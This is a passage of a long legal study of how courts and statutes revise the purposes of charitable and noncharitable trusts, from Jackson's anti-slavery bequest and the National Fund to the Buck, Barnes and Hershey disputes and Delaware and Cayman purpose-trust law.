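The court first had to decide whether the gifts were charitable when Jackson died. Gray held that the $10,000 gift was, since its method was to educate the public on a moral question. He also noted that the English statute of 1601, which judges used as a guide to charity, had included the redemption of captives. The fugitives' fund was harder because helping slaves to escape was then illegal. But the trustees could lawfully have fed and clothed fugitives or bought their freedom, so he upheld the gift for those uses. Jackson had also written that the trustees should answer to nobody. Gray called this clause void because a donor cannot both have the permanence that the law gives to charities and remove the public's means of enforcing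 them.

Counsel for the heirs then argued that the purpose was complete, because Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to educate, feed or clothe them, and they were now free. Gray replied that the immediate purpose was the moral education of the people, which would be needed as long as selfishness and cruelty lasted, and that the ultimate object was to better the condition of black Americans. The will does not state this ultimate object explicitly. Gray inferred it partly from the gift to fugitives and partly from Jackson's hope that his trustees would become a permanent organisation and attract more donations. The heirs' reading was closer to the words of the $10,000 gift, but Gray rejected it by describing Jackson's aim more broadly. Whether a court finds a purpose complete therefore depends largely on how broadly it describes that purpose.

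He also had an English precedent. Lady Mico had left £1,000 in 1670 "to redeem poor slaves", and by the 1820s the fund had grown a hundredfold. Those who brought the case proposed to buy the freedom of slaves in the British colonies, but Parliament's abolition of slavery made that impossible, and the court put the money into schools for the freed people. Thomas Betton's charity had a similar aim, but his will of 1723 referred to British slaves "in Turkey or Barbary", so the court refused to send his money to the West Indies and gave it to charity schools in England and Wales.

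In January 1867 the court sent Jackson's two valid gifts to a master, John Codman, to settle the details. Four of the seven serving trustees wanted to divide the larger fund between a society that ran schools for freed people and the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a New York weekly with a circulation of no more than 3,000. The other three wanted everything to go to the schools, and Codman agreed with them. He thought the nearest thing to freeing slaves was to educate them for self-government, and that the paper would do little for them. The copies he saw mostly urged political measures, including the impeachment of the president. The court accepted his plan. It gave the $1,049.90 left in the fugitives' fund to poor people of African descent in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

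Counsel Stack's *Attorney General v. Garrison*, a sequel from 1869, records that four of the trustees, including Phillips and Jackson's brother Edmund, thought no more than $5,000 should go to the schools. The judges unanimously held that the decree required the society to spend the money on them. So the court's view of what Jackson would have wanted prevailed over that of four trustees he had chosen. Those trustees may have understood him better, but they were also campaigners with plans of their own.

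The women's rights gift failed. Its stated object was to change the law, and Gray held that courts could not treat a plan to change the laws they administered as a charity, whatever its merits. Cy-près did not apply because there was no charitable purpose to revise. The gift was also void as a private trust, because it named no particular people who were to benefit and had no time limit. Jackson had meant a third of the residue of his estate to go to the same cause after his daughter Eliza Eddy and her daughter had died, but that share was to go to his heirs instead. Eddy later left Stone and Anthony sums equal to what had come to her from her father, as Justice Devens noted in *Bacon v. Ransom* in 1885.

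The two gifts were similar in substance, since any campaign to end slavery was bound to affect the law. Jackson's wording made the difference, because he wrote of public sentiment in one clause and of "the passage of laws" in the other.

### A Jewish bequest and a Christian chapel

Gray had to defend cy-près against its bad reputation. Counsel for the heirs said that it belonged to a government of men and not of laws, and their criticism had some support in English cases. In *Da Costa v De Pas* (1754), a testator had left money to establish a *jesuba*, an assembly for reading the Jewish law. English law at the time regarded this purpose as charitable but illegal, because it promoted a religion other than Christianity. The money went to support a Christian chapel at a foundling hospital instead of returning to his family.

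Gray answered that a court exercising its ordinary power over trusts could not have done this. The Crown disposed of the bequest by sign manual, an order under the monarch's signature, which it could use when a gift was charitable but illegal, or when a donor gave to charity in general without creating a trust. The Crown did not have to stay near the donor's wishes. Lawyers used the name cy-près for both this power and the court's, and Gray blamed the confusion for much of the discredit attached to the court's doctrine. He doubted that the royal power could exist in a republic.

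Judges could also move some way from a donor's purpose when the law ruled out the obvious alternatives. In 1619 Lord Bacon dealt with an endowment made before the Reformation, a quarter of which paid a priest to pray for the souls of the donor and others. The change of religion had made that impossible, so he divided the quarter between the poor of two towns. The donor would probably have regretted the loss of the prayers, but a pious man of his time might at least have endowed relief of the poor. The man who left money for a *jesuba* would not have endowed the purpose that replaced it.

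### A fund to pay off the national debt

On 9 January 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner of Barings bank, anonymously put almost £500,000 in trust to pay off the British national debt. The trustees were to reinvest all the income until the fund, alone or with other money, could pay off the whole debt. Such a long accumulation might have broken the rules against perpetuities, so Parliament had passed an exemption a few weeks earlier, after considering and rejecting a limit such as 100 years. Farrer hoped that a visibly growing fund would persuade other rich people to add to it, but few did. The largest later gift, from Lord Dalziel, was worth a little over £400,000.

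In 1928 the fund was worth about 0.007 per cent of a debt of £7.6 billion. By July 2020 it had reached £512 million, about 0.026 per cent of a debt of £2,004 billion, so it had grown faster than the debt but was still far too small to pay it off. Governments had long since abandoned the policy of paying off the debt, which the Second World War had greatly increased. The expert witnesses agreed that the chance of the fund ever being large enough was "vanishingly small".

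The Attorney General went to court to have the money put towards the debt at once. Representatives of Farrer's and Dalziel's families replied that the trust had never been valid, because its purpose was impossible from the beginning, and that the money belonged to them. Zacaroli rejected their claim in his first judgment, on 9 November 2020, holding that the purpose had failed only later. An Oxford economist had run 10,000 projections from the standpoint of 1928, and in all reasonable cases the fund eventually paid off the debt. The economist had assumed that the debt would stay at £7.6 billion, a generous assumption, but the judge also took account of the government's repayment policy at the time and the possibility of more donations. He added that he would have found a general charitable intent if he had needed to.

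The Attorney General had also argued that the purpose was only to reduce the debt, and that the rule about waiting was a matter of timing, like the ten-year deadline in *Laing*. Zacaroli disagreed. Letting the fund grow until it could discharge the debt was part of Farrer's aim, so the court would have to use cy-près rather than make an administrative change.

The court then had to choose a substitute purpose. By the second hearing, in December 2021, the fund stood at about £600 million and the national debt at £2,277.6 billion. The Attorney General proposed changing one clause of the deed so that the whole fund would be handed over on a date in early 2022 to reduce the debt. The trustee, Zedra Fiduciary Services, proposed a new charitable trust that could support any charitable purpose in the United Kingdom. It preferred to work as a "wholesaler", making grants and loans through existing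 charities, and argued that putting the money toward the debt would be a futile, symbolic gesture.

The figures supported the trustee's case. The economist calculated that, even if the debt had stopped growing, the payment would save about £5.6 million a year in real-terms interest, enough to raise spending on each primary-school pupil by £1.19. The government expected to run a deficit of £183 billion that year, and £600 million would cover little more than a day of it.

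On 21 January 2022 Zacaroli nevertheless chose the Attorney General's scheme. He found that the spirit of Farrer's gift was to help free the nation from debt, and that Farrer's letters nearly always linked the gift to the nation with repayment. Reducing the debt was also plainly close to the original purpose of discharging it. The trustee's strongest argument concerned present circumstances. Zacaroli accepted that the money could do a great deal of good elsewhere, but he did not think this outweighed the other two factors, and he said that deciding the best use of the fund was not his job. Reducing the debt would also benefit the whole nation, however slightly, while grants would benefit only the people the chosen charities served.

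The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *H.M. Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2023) dates the order changing the deed to 21 December 2022. The Court of Appeal dismissed the trustee's appeal in November 2023. According to Civil Society's *Appeal to redistribute National Fund's £600m to charities fails*, the court found that Farrer had never intended to set up a permanent endowment for general charity.

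Sanderson and co-authors, in an article on the appeal, think the decision was justified but exposes flaws in the reforms meant to make cy-près more flexible. The court could intervene partly because the old purpose was no longer an effective use of the money, yet it chose a new use with almost no measurable effect. But the trustee's scheme would have let the new trustee spend £600 million on any charitable purpose, leaving very little of Farrer's choice.

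## Disputed revisions and what they show

Beryl Buck, of Marin County, north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for needy people in the county and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Her main asset was a block of shares in a small oil company, which her estate valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $253 million. By the mid-1980s, Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

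The San Francisco Foundation, which decided how to spend the income, was a community foundation, a charity that manages gifts from many donors for one region. It served Marin and four other counties. Dale (1987) explains in *The Buck Trust* that the foundation had a "variance power" to change a donor's purposes without going to court, but only if its distribution committee was unanimous. In January 1984 four members voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against, and one abstained. The foundation treated this majority as enough authority to ask a court for cy-près instead. It wanted to spend an unspecified share of the income in the other four counties after a three-year transition.

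### Obsolete or merely inconvenient

The foundation argued that the size of the fund, the county's wealth and the greater needs elsewhere made the restriction impracticable, inexpedient and inefficient. It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs, but its own files still weakened its argument. A year before the petition, its director had written that worthwhile requests from Marin would exceed the fund's income for at least five more years. A consultant it hired had concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs, and the foundation did not show his study to the attorney general.

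Its supporters had a better argument about what Buck would have wanted. John Simon, a Yale law professor, pointed out that donors usually match the breadth of a gift to its size, and that Buck might have shared such unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours. John Cook, her lawyer and next-door neighbour, disagreed. He recalled that she and her husband had always thought the shares were worth far more than their quoted price, and he believed she would have kept the restriction at any value.

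The trial began in February 1986 before Judge Homer Thompson, with about three dozen lawyers. Forty-six people and groups who hoped to benefit supported the San Francisco Foundation. The county, a council of Marin charities, the two trustees who managed the investments (Cook and a bank) and the attorney general opposed it. To show that the money would do more good elsewhere, the foundation's staff had to testify that their own Marin grants had been inefficient. Charities that the foundation had praised for years were now on what the press called a "hit list", and they turned against the foundation. By the foundation's own account, some of the grants had been questionable, including $20,000 to a homeowners' association for a swimming coach.

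After nearly six months the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned. Some of the forty-six continued the case, so Thompson still had to rule, and on 15 August 1986 he refused cy-près. He found that Buck had meant the money for Marin whatever it was worth. The trust paid the lawyers more than $12 million, which exceeded the estate's original valuation of the shares.

Nobody appealed, so the trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, although people often cite it as the leading case on donors' wishes. Dale thinks the foundation could have won only by persuading a higher court to widen the meaning of "impracticable". It would have had a better chance under the Uniform Trust Code, which includes waste as a ground for cy-près, but a judge would still have had to accept that meeting real needs in a rich county was wasteful.

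The restriction was also looser than the dispute suggested, because Buck's will required trustees to spend the money in Marin but did not limit the benefits to residents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*, Thompson later heard 21 competing proposals for major projects that would benefit "all humankind".

Pennsylvania's courts have treated surplus wealth less consistently. In 1909 the chocolate manufacturer Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine endowed a school for orphans, and in 1918 he added the controlling shares of his company. The trust's income nearly always exceeded the school's costs, and in 1963 a court let the trustees use some of the surplus to build a medical centre for Pennsylvania State University. *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey's Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid*, a hostile article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy,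 puts the cost at $50 million and 543 acres of land, and blames the attorney general as well as the board. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, says the money was a quarter of the school's endowment.

By 1999 the trust had $750 million of unspent income, and the trustees applied again, this time to set up an institute to study the problems of needy children. Judge Warren Morgan refused because he considered the institute outside the founders' intentions. Yet the institute seems at least as close to the purpose of an orphanage as the medical school was. The surplus remained, and in 2014 the school reported an endowment of $12.2 billion and a yearly budget of $259 million.

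### A purpose the law forbade

Augustus Bacon, a United States senator, wrote a will in 1911 that left land to his home city of Macon, Georgia, for a park that only white people could use. The city ran the park, Baconsfield, on those terms for years, then admitted black residents because it believed the Constitution required it. Members of the park's board sued to replace the city with private trustees, but in 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that even private trustees could not segregate the park.

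The trustees of Bacon's estate then asked the Georgia courts to give the land to his heirs. Black citizens of Macon and the state's attorney general asked the courts to use cy-près to strike out the racial restriction and keep the park open. According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Evans v. Abney* (1970), the trial judge refused to apply cy-près because Bacon had made segregation an inseparable part of his plan. Bacon had written that the two races should be "forever separate" in their recreation and that nobody should ever put the land to any other use. The judge therefore found no general charitable intent, and the heirs took the park.

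The Supreme Court upheld this result. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Georgia judges had applied neutral rules of trust law without any racial motive, and that the loss of such trusts was "part of the price we pay" for letting the dead control property. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought a park open to everyone would have carried out more of Bacon's plan than no park at all. Bacon had left the heirs nothing in the land, and they could not lawfully have run a segregated theatre or restaurant there either. Justice William Brennan, also dissenting, stressed the public's stake. The city had spent about $46,000 buying out other people's interests in the land, and federal workers had turned a wilderness into a park in the 1930s. He thought a state could not close a public park solely to avoid desegregating it.

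The Georgia judges described Bacon's aim as narrowly as they could, whereas Horace Gray in Massachusetts had described Francis Jackson's anti-slavery aim broadly enough to outlast slavery. Bacon's wording explains much of the difference. He was so emphatic about one condition that, when it became unlawful, the judges thought he would rather lose the park. A founder who insists that a term never change may therefore cause the whole trust to end if that term fails. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court could have kept the park without finding a general intent.

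### Money trouble and who caused it

Albert Barnes hung his collection, which included dozens of works by Renoir, Cézanne and Picasso, in a gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. The agreement that governed his foundation required the art to stay there as he had arranged it. He died in 1951. In the early 1990s a judge let the foundation send 83 paintings on a world tour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The man who said move*. In 2002 the board asked for permission to move the whole collection to the centre of Philadelphia.

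The Barnes Foundation's board said the foundation was running out of money. Three Philadelphia foundations had promised to help raise $150 million, but only if the collection moved. According to *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2004), Judge Stanley Ott approved the move in December 2004 because he thought the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke. Students at the foundation's school had argued that it could close the deficit by raising admission prices and selling assets, including a Courbet that was not part of Barnes's displays. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), Ott calculated that such sales would raise only $20 million, and he called the move "the least drastic modification" of Barnes's plan.

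Ott changed the terms by equitable deviation, the power that covers administrative terms, so he never had to find that the foundation's educational purpose had failed. This helped the board, since the paintings could plainly still teach people in Lower Merion. But Barnes cared intensely about how and where people saw them, so to him the location was probably part of the purpose.

Critics also asked who had caused the shortage. Earlier boards had spent heavily on lawsuits, including a long fight with neighbours over a car park. Barnes himself had contributed by limiting visitors and restricting the trustees' investments. The fundraising offer then gave the board a strong reason to think that only a move would work, since nobody had offered $150 million for staying. The county later proposed a way to make the foundation solvent at its existing site, at no cost to taxpayers, but Ott refused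 to reopen the case. The Broad Street Review, a Philadelphia arts journal, called the necessity of the move "alleged" and the judge the "Great Enabler" of a heist.

A court that ignores the cause of a hardship rewards trustees who let a purpose fail or did not look for money to preserve it. But if the court refuses relief because the trustees were at fault, the public loses the collection when the foundation closes. A better response is to replace the trustees who caused the hardship, then ask the new ones whether the change is still necessary.

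### Selling control of a company

In 2002 the Hershey trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling stake in Hershey Foods so that the school would depend less on a single company. The plan would not have changed the trust's purpose. The stake carried 77 per cent of the votes, and Education Week (2002) put its share of the equity at about a third. Former pupils, residents of the town and the attorney general, Mike Fisher, objected almost at once. The best offer, from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, was $12.5 billion for all of Hershey Foods, according to Fortune (2016).

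Fisher asked the county court to require the court's approval for any sale. On 4 September Judge Morgan, who had refused the institute three years earlier, barred the trustees from committing to a sale until he had ruled on the request. His reasons appear in the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002). He found that the school did not need the money, since its officers had sworn in 1999 that its income was more than sufficient, and that a buyer would probably cut jobs and might close plants. Hershey had built the company, the school and the town together, and had kept control of the company in the trust until he died in 1945. By 2002 most board members lived far away, one of them in Los Angeles.

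The board voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. The appeal court upheld Morgan's order on 18 September, holding only that he had apparently reasonable grounds for it. No court decided whether the trustees could have gone ahead.

The dissenting appeal judge, Dante Pellegrini, thought they could. The trust deed gave the trustees full power over investments, and he saw no basis for letting the attorney general take part in their decisions before they had reached an agreement. He warned that the majority's view would allow the attorney general to involve himself in the running of every charity in the state. Robert Sitkoff, who co-wrote the perpetuities study, later criticised the concentration of the trust's wealth, telling *Fortune* that it exposed money for needy children to avoidable risk.

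Morgan's concern for local jobs was hard to reconcile with the usual rule that trustees act only for the beneficiaries, here the children. His point about control was stronger, because Hershey's conduct suggested that he wanted the company, the school and the town to stay together. But Hershey had not told the trustees to keep the shares. If courts infer such a duty from a founder's conduct, trustees cannot know in advance what they are free to do.

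Later changes made a sale even harder. According to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*, Morgan ended his order in October because the sale was off, but he required the trustees to give the attorney general written notice of any future plan to sell control. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Dangerous Precedent for Donors* reports that the state also passed a law requiring charitable trustees to consider economic harm to their town and to notify the attorney general. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove to a court that they are entitled to proceed. The article opposes the law and calls it a revolution. In practice, the law gave Hershey's trust a restriction that Hershey had never written.

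### An end date, and an applicant who wanted the money early

Benjamin Franklin set a fixed schedule instead of relying on later revision. In a codicil of 1789 he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5 per cent to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. By the end of the second century he expected about £4 million, which the city and the state would share and spend as they chose. He wrote that he did not presume "to carry my Views farther."

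The lending plan failed early in Boston. Apprenticeships declined, applicants struggled to find people to guarantee their loans, and by 1836 less than 6 per cent of the fund was out on loan. The managers made no loans after 1886 and invested the money instead. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891 without success, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. In 1894 the fund stood at $431,395.70, well short of Franklin's forecast, so the managers paid out the proportion he had specified, 100/131 of the capital with some interest. The money went into a technical school, and the industrialist Andrew Carnegie matched it.

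In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature passed an act to give the rest of the fund to that school at once, if the state's Supreme Judicial Court agreed. The Franklin Foundation, whose members managed both the fund and the school, applied to the court. The fund held about $1.6 million, and the school had more students than it could easily accommodate. In *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General* (1960), the judges accepted that nobody could make the loans Franklin had described, but they refused to end the trust because he had also wanted to make large gifts to the city and the state after two hundred years, and that was still possible.

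The judges also saw that the foundation had gone to the legislature because, if it had asked for cy-près, it would have had to compete with other charities for the money. An applicant's interest is a reason for suspicion, but it can't disqualify the applicant, because people with something to gain are often the only ones willing to pay for a case. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) heard an appeal by a Cape Cod arts centre that wanted to use cy-près to replace another charity as the recipient of a gift. The attorney general had appealed alongside it. Open competition, of the kind Thompson held for the Buck money, is a more useful safeguard than excluding interested applicants.

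In Boston the managers later used the money for loans to medical students. In December 1993 the court held that the trust had expired on 30 June 1991 and that the city and state should receive the remaining money, nearly $5 million, according to Nealon (1993) in *The Boston Globe*. The school's president said the school lived "hand to mouth" and had been counting on the money. According to a later note on a reposted copy of her article, the legislature then passed a law giving the school the funds after all. By then the money belonged to public bodies that could give it away, so no court had to alter Franklin's plan.

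Philadelphia's fund had reached only about $2 million by 1990. According to *The Last Page*, the city first planned to spend its share of $520,000 on promoting tourism. After a public outcry, a panel recommended educating young people in trades and applied sciences, which was closer to Franklin's interests. He had left this choice entirely open, and the residents' objections partly filled the role of a judge under cy-près.

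### A board that chose a new disease

The March of Dimes changed its purpose without a court order or a date set in advance. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio, and its donors, many of whom gave only a few coins, paid for much of the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine. When the vaccine proved safe and effective in 1955, the foundation had nearly achieved its purpose. In 1958 its leaders turned to birth defects and, for a time, arthritis.

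They could do this because the foundation was a nonprofit corporation that raised and spent money each year, not a large endowment held on terms fixed by a dead founder. As with Turgot's subscriptions, people who cared only about polio could stop giving, but the foundation did not end when the need did. It had staff, volunteers and a well-known name, and it found another need. Its new work may well have been worth doing, but the people who ran the organisation decided that it should continue, and no outsider had to agree that the new cause was close to the old one.

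### Who may object

A person can bring a case only with standing, a legally recognised stake in the outcome. In a charity case, usually only the trustees and the attorney general have it. This rule protects trustees from lawsuits by everyone who dislikes their decisions, but a breach may go unchallenged if the attorney general does nothing.

Opponents of the Barnes move met this rule repeatedly. In 2008 Ott refused a request from the county and a residents' group, the Friends of the Barnes Foundation, to rehear the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Barnes gets go-ahead to move art* (2008) reported that he called the group's concern "real and commendable" but said the group lacked an "actual interest". After another attempt failed, he ordered the objectors to repay $40,000 of the foundation's costs, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

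Former pupils of the Hershey school had a closer connection, since many had grown up there and their association supported the current children. Their complaints led the attorney general to investigate and then agree on reforms with the trustees. Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* explains that the trustees and the attorney general later changed that agreement, and the association sued to restore the original. The trial court dismissed the suit, and in 2006 Pennsylvania's highest court held that the association had no standing.

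The rule on who may enforce a public charitable trust remains strict. In August 2026 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2026) decided a dispute over a stadium in a Boston park. According to a summary by law.co, the court held that the challengers could not enforce the trust's terms because they were neither trustees nor the attorney general and had no interest distinct from the public's.

Standing matters most when the trustees and the attorney general agree, because there may then be nobody with the right to oppose the change in court. The judge has to rely on arguments and evidence from people who want it. Judges can reduce this problem by letting outsiders take part. Thompson admitted the forty-six objectors to the Buck trial, and they continued to pursue the petition after the trustee gave up. Without them, the case would have ended in a settlement with no reasoned ruling.

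### What attorneys general choose to fight

Most American attorneys general are elected politicians with small charity staffs, so they can pursue only a few cases and have reason to choose disputes that anger voters. Fisher was the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania in 2002, and *The Sale That Never Happened* (2026), an anonymous blog post by The Gipster, attributes his action against the Hershey sale to his candidacy. The timing is suggestive, but the threat to jobs was also a plausible reason, and Morgan agreed that the threat was real.

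Fisher was also attorney general when the Barnes board first asked to move. A 2009 documentary, *The Art of the Steal*, argued that he had failed to act neutrally in that case. He went to court to stop Hershey's trustees from using a power their deed gave them, yet critics accuse him of helping the Barnes trustees escape an explicit restriction. Both positions suited influential people in the region, but they may also have been honest judgements about two very different charities.

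In the Buck case the attorney general's office seemed to change sides. In 1980 it obtained an order for yearly reports from the foundation and suggested that Marin might one day reach charitable "saturation". By the trial it opposed any change. Its staff said their position had always been consistent, but Dale reports that most observers saw a reversal. The office may simply have learned more, since the foundation had never given it the study of the county's needs it had asked for. Public opinion had also moved, as newspapers at first friendly to the petition came to describe it as will-busting.

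These cases show that the same official decides both whether to enforce a trust's purpose and whether to support revising it, and that nobody can easily make that official explain either choice. They do not show that attorneys general always follow votes. Georgia's attorney general argued for an integrated Baconsfield in the late 1960s, contrary to what local politics might suggest.

### How often revision succeeds

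We cannot tell from these disputes how often courts grant cy-près, because they became famous for their large sums or shocking facts, and because somebody paid lawyers to contest them. Most requests are probably much more routine. Nonprofit Issues' *Court approves cy pres of trust to conversion foundation* (2022) describes a typical one. William Cohen, who died in 1947, left income to three churches and a local hospital. After the nonprofit hospital was sold, a Pennsylvania court gave its share to the charitable foundation that the sale had created, and an appeal court rejected an argument that the churches should divide it.

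The accounts of these disputes do not include a count of all petitions, contested and uncontested, which a success rate would require. Even a complete count of court cases would miss many revisions. In Massachusetts, for example, the attorney general can agree to lift a restriction on a charity's fund if the fund is at least 20 years old and worth no more than $75,000, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. Community foundations with variance powers do not need a court either, and Dale did not know how often they had used those powers.

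He also knew of no evidence on whether easier revision discourages giving, although many writers on the Buck case asserted that it did. He suggested checking whether donations in England fell after Parliament widened cy-près in 1960. Trustees who never apply are even harder to count. Some have no reason to apply because their charity's purpose is still workable, but others may be running a nearly useless charity because they cannot afford a lawsuit.

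## Changing purpose trusts and company-owning foundations

Most of these disputes concerned charities, where an attorney general can go to court. Ana's bakery fund has no equivalent official. If she created it under Delaware law, title 12 of the Delaware Code would supply most of the rules on who could enforce it and how anyone could change its purpose, but her deed could override many of them.

### Who can sue in Delaware

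Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, as reproduced by CounselStack, allows a trust with no beneficiary to serve any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". Ana can name an enforcer in the deed, such as Dora, a retired baker. If she names nobody, or if the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for trust and company disputes, can appoint one. Another section lets Ana sue as the settlor.

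The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* rewrote section 3556 in August 2025, for existing trusts as well as new ones. An enforcer is now a fiduciary, with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, unless the deed provides otherwise. The act also makes clear that people do not become beneficiaries merely because the trust pays them to further its purpose. If Ben uses Ana's money to pay an apprentice baker, the payments alone do not give the apprentice a right to sue. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) presents this as an advantage for settlors, because recipients cannot demand accounts or interfere with the purpose.

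Suppose Ben lets the bakery switch to frozen dough and Dora, his old friend, does nothing. The court can't use its power to fill a vacancy, because Dora still holds the post and says she is willing to serve. Somebody has to ask the court to remove her. Section 3556 allows a petition from a person whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public. The apprentice might qualify because he is learning the old method, but a villager who misses the bread might not. The section gives the attorney general no role. It also lists no grounds for removing an enforcer, so the judge would have to decide how much inaction justifies removal.

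Ana's deed can also take away the right to petition and give Dora exclusive standing, so that nobody else may enforce the trust. It can release Dora from a fiduciary's duties, or keep them but excuse any failure short of wilful misconduct. The code defines wilful misconduct as intentional wrongdoing, which excludes even recklessness, so an enforcer who never looked at the accounts would probably not be liable. Ana might then be the only other person who could act, and it is unclear whether an exclusive-standing clause would bar her too.

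Since July 2026, beneficiaries have been able to fill a vacant office, including an enforcer's, by unanimous consent if the deed provides no workable method, according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The bakery fund has no beneficiaries, so someone would have to petition the court or the remaining parties would have to agree on a successor. The same act requires two people who share a role to act unanimously unless the deed provides otherwise. A settlor who names two enforcers as a precaution may therefore let a passive one block the other, whereas a majority of three can act.

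In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026), the law professor Bridget Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was an enforcement institution, never a general theory of human flourishing. It ensured that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. She sees the spread of purpose trusts as a response to real limitations of the old rule, but thinks that the move from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes has displaced people who held rights and left trustees with more discretion. Her extreme case is a trust to maintain an artificial intelligence companion forever. She proposes renaming and reclassifying purpose trusts, and subjecting them to stricter fiduciary duties, more oversight, time limits, and caps on the resources that anyone can commit to them.

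Grant's reasoning in the bishop's case supports her. The *Astor* decision fits less well, because appointing an enforcer does not make a vague purpose clear. Even when the purpose is clear, an enforcer only partly replaces a beneficiary. Clara would sue Ben for spending her school fees because she wants the fees, but Dora loses nothing when the bread gets worse.

### When Delaware lets a court revise the purpose

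Cy-près traditionally applies only to charity, but Delaware extended its statutory version to noncharitable purposes in 2007. Section 3541, in the Delaware Code's *Chapter 35. Trusts*, expressly covers trusts under section 3556. The Court of Chancery must modify or end such a trust, and apply the property consistently with the settlor's purposes, if the trust's purpose has become unlawful under the state or federal constitution or if the trust "would otherwise no longer serve" any charitable or noncharitable purpose.

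These grounds are much narrower than those in the Uniform Trust Code, which also include impracticability and waste. A constitutional ruling would satisfy the first ground, but an ordinary statute banning Ana's baking method might not. The second ground might apply if the bakery burned down and nobody wanted to rebuild it. It would not apply merely because the bakery was losing customers or because Ana's money could do far more good elsewhere. The deed overrides the court's power, so Ana could provide for a different outcome.

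*In re Latimer Trust* (Laster, 2013) concerned a trust with more money than its purpose required. In 1924 Mary Latimer put $5,000 in trust to maintain two family burial lots in a Wilmington cemetery. By 2013 the fund was worth about $500,000, and the trustee had spent $13,070.50 on the lots in the previous ten years. The cemetery, which had about 22,000 graves and an annual deficit, asked with the trustee's support for 3 per cent of the fund each year, or about $15,000, for the lots and its general upkeep. The judge, J. Travis Laster, refused, remarking that the petition asked him to use his powers over trusts as "an equitable Robin Hood".

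The cemetery could not use ordinary cy-près because a trust for particular family graves is not charitable. It could not use section 3541 because that section does not cover burial trusts, which are authorised by a different section. Laster added that even if section 3541 had applied, the petition would have failed its first condition. This reasoning was not necessary to the result, but it follows the section's wording closely. A hundredfold surplus is therefore unlikely to justify revising a Delaware purpose trust that can still do what the settlor asked.

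The Uniform Trust Code lets a court remove surplus property from a purpose trust. Under Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, the court must find that the trust has more property than its intended use requires. The excess then goes to the settlor, if living, or to the settlor's successors, unless the deed directs otherwise. Such a rule would have sent Latimer's surplus to her successors and left the cemetery with nothing. It also gives relatives a reason to watch the trust, although they benefit from showing that the purpose needs less money. Section 3556 has no such rule. It restricts the property to its intended use until the trust ends, when the deed or a default rule determines who receives what is left.

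### How insiders can change it without a court

For a recent trust, an exception to section 3541 matters more in practice. Under section 3342, a living settlor, all the trustees and other fiduciaries, and all the beneficiaries can agree to rewrite an irrevocable trust without a judge, even if the change violates a material purpose of the trust. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, and the 2025 act made clear that nobody has to consent in their place. Any serving enforcer must state in writing that he or she consents or does not object.

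Ana, Ben and Dora could therefore agree to turn the bakery fund into a fund for a golf course. Ana can prevent this by writing a ban on such changes into the deed when she creates the trust. Dora can refuse to sign, and under the code a fiduciary has no duty to consent. If she signs, the Court of Chancery can rule on the change's validity only if an interested person asks it to. The people most likely to count as interested are those who signed, and they can waive the right to contest the change.

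This method of revision ends when Ana dies. The survivors can still settle many questions about the trust out of court, but they cannot change its purpose in a way that section 3303 would forbid a court to order. This is nearly the reverse of what Mill proposed, because Delaware law makes the purpose easiest to change during the founder's lifetime and almost impossible to change afterward. A company can also be a settlor, and it may exist indefinitely. The heading of section 3342 refers to a living settlor, but its text does not explain how that applies to a company, so the purpose could remain open to this kind of change for as long as the company exists.

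### Three offshore laws with their own procedures

The Cayman Islands, Jersey and Bermuda compete with Delaware for this kind of business, and each has a statute on revising a noncharitable purpose. The three statutes differ most in how much they restrict the judge.

Cayman's special trusts are usually called STAR trusts, after the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law of 1997. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, but only its enforcers can sue, even if it has beneficiaries. The deed may give an enforcer a duty to enforce the trust or only a right, in which case the enforcer may lawfully do nothing. At least one trustee must ordinarily be a licensed trust company, so a regulator has some power over that trustee.

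The trustee must apply to the court for revision when carrying out the trust becomes impossible, impracticable, unlawful or contrary to public policy, or when the trust is obsolete, meaning that changed circumstances prevent it from achieving its general intent. The trustee need not apply if the deed provides its own method of reform. Otherwise the court revises the trust cy-près. If it cannot do so consistently with the general intent, the trustee must dispose of the property as if the trust had failed.

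The Cayman rule puts the duty to apply on the trustee, which is useful because trustees of an obsolete trust often have no reason to disturb it. It does not help when a trustee claims that the trust is working. An enforcer could sue for breach of the duty, but this again depends on an active enforcer.

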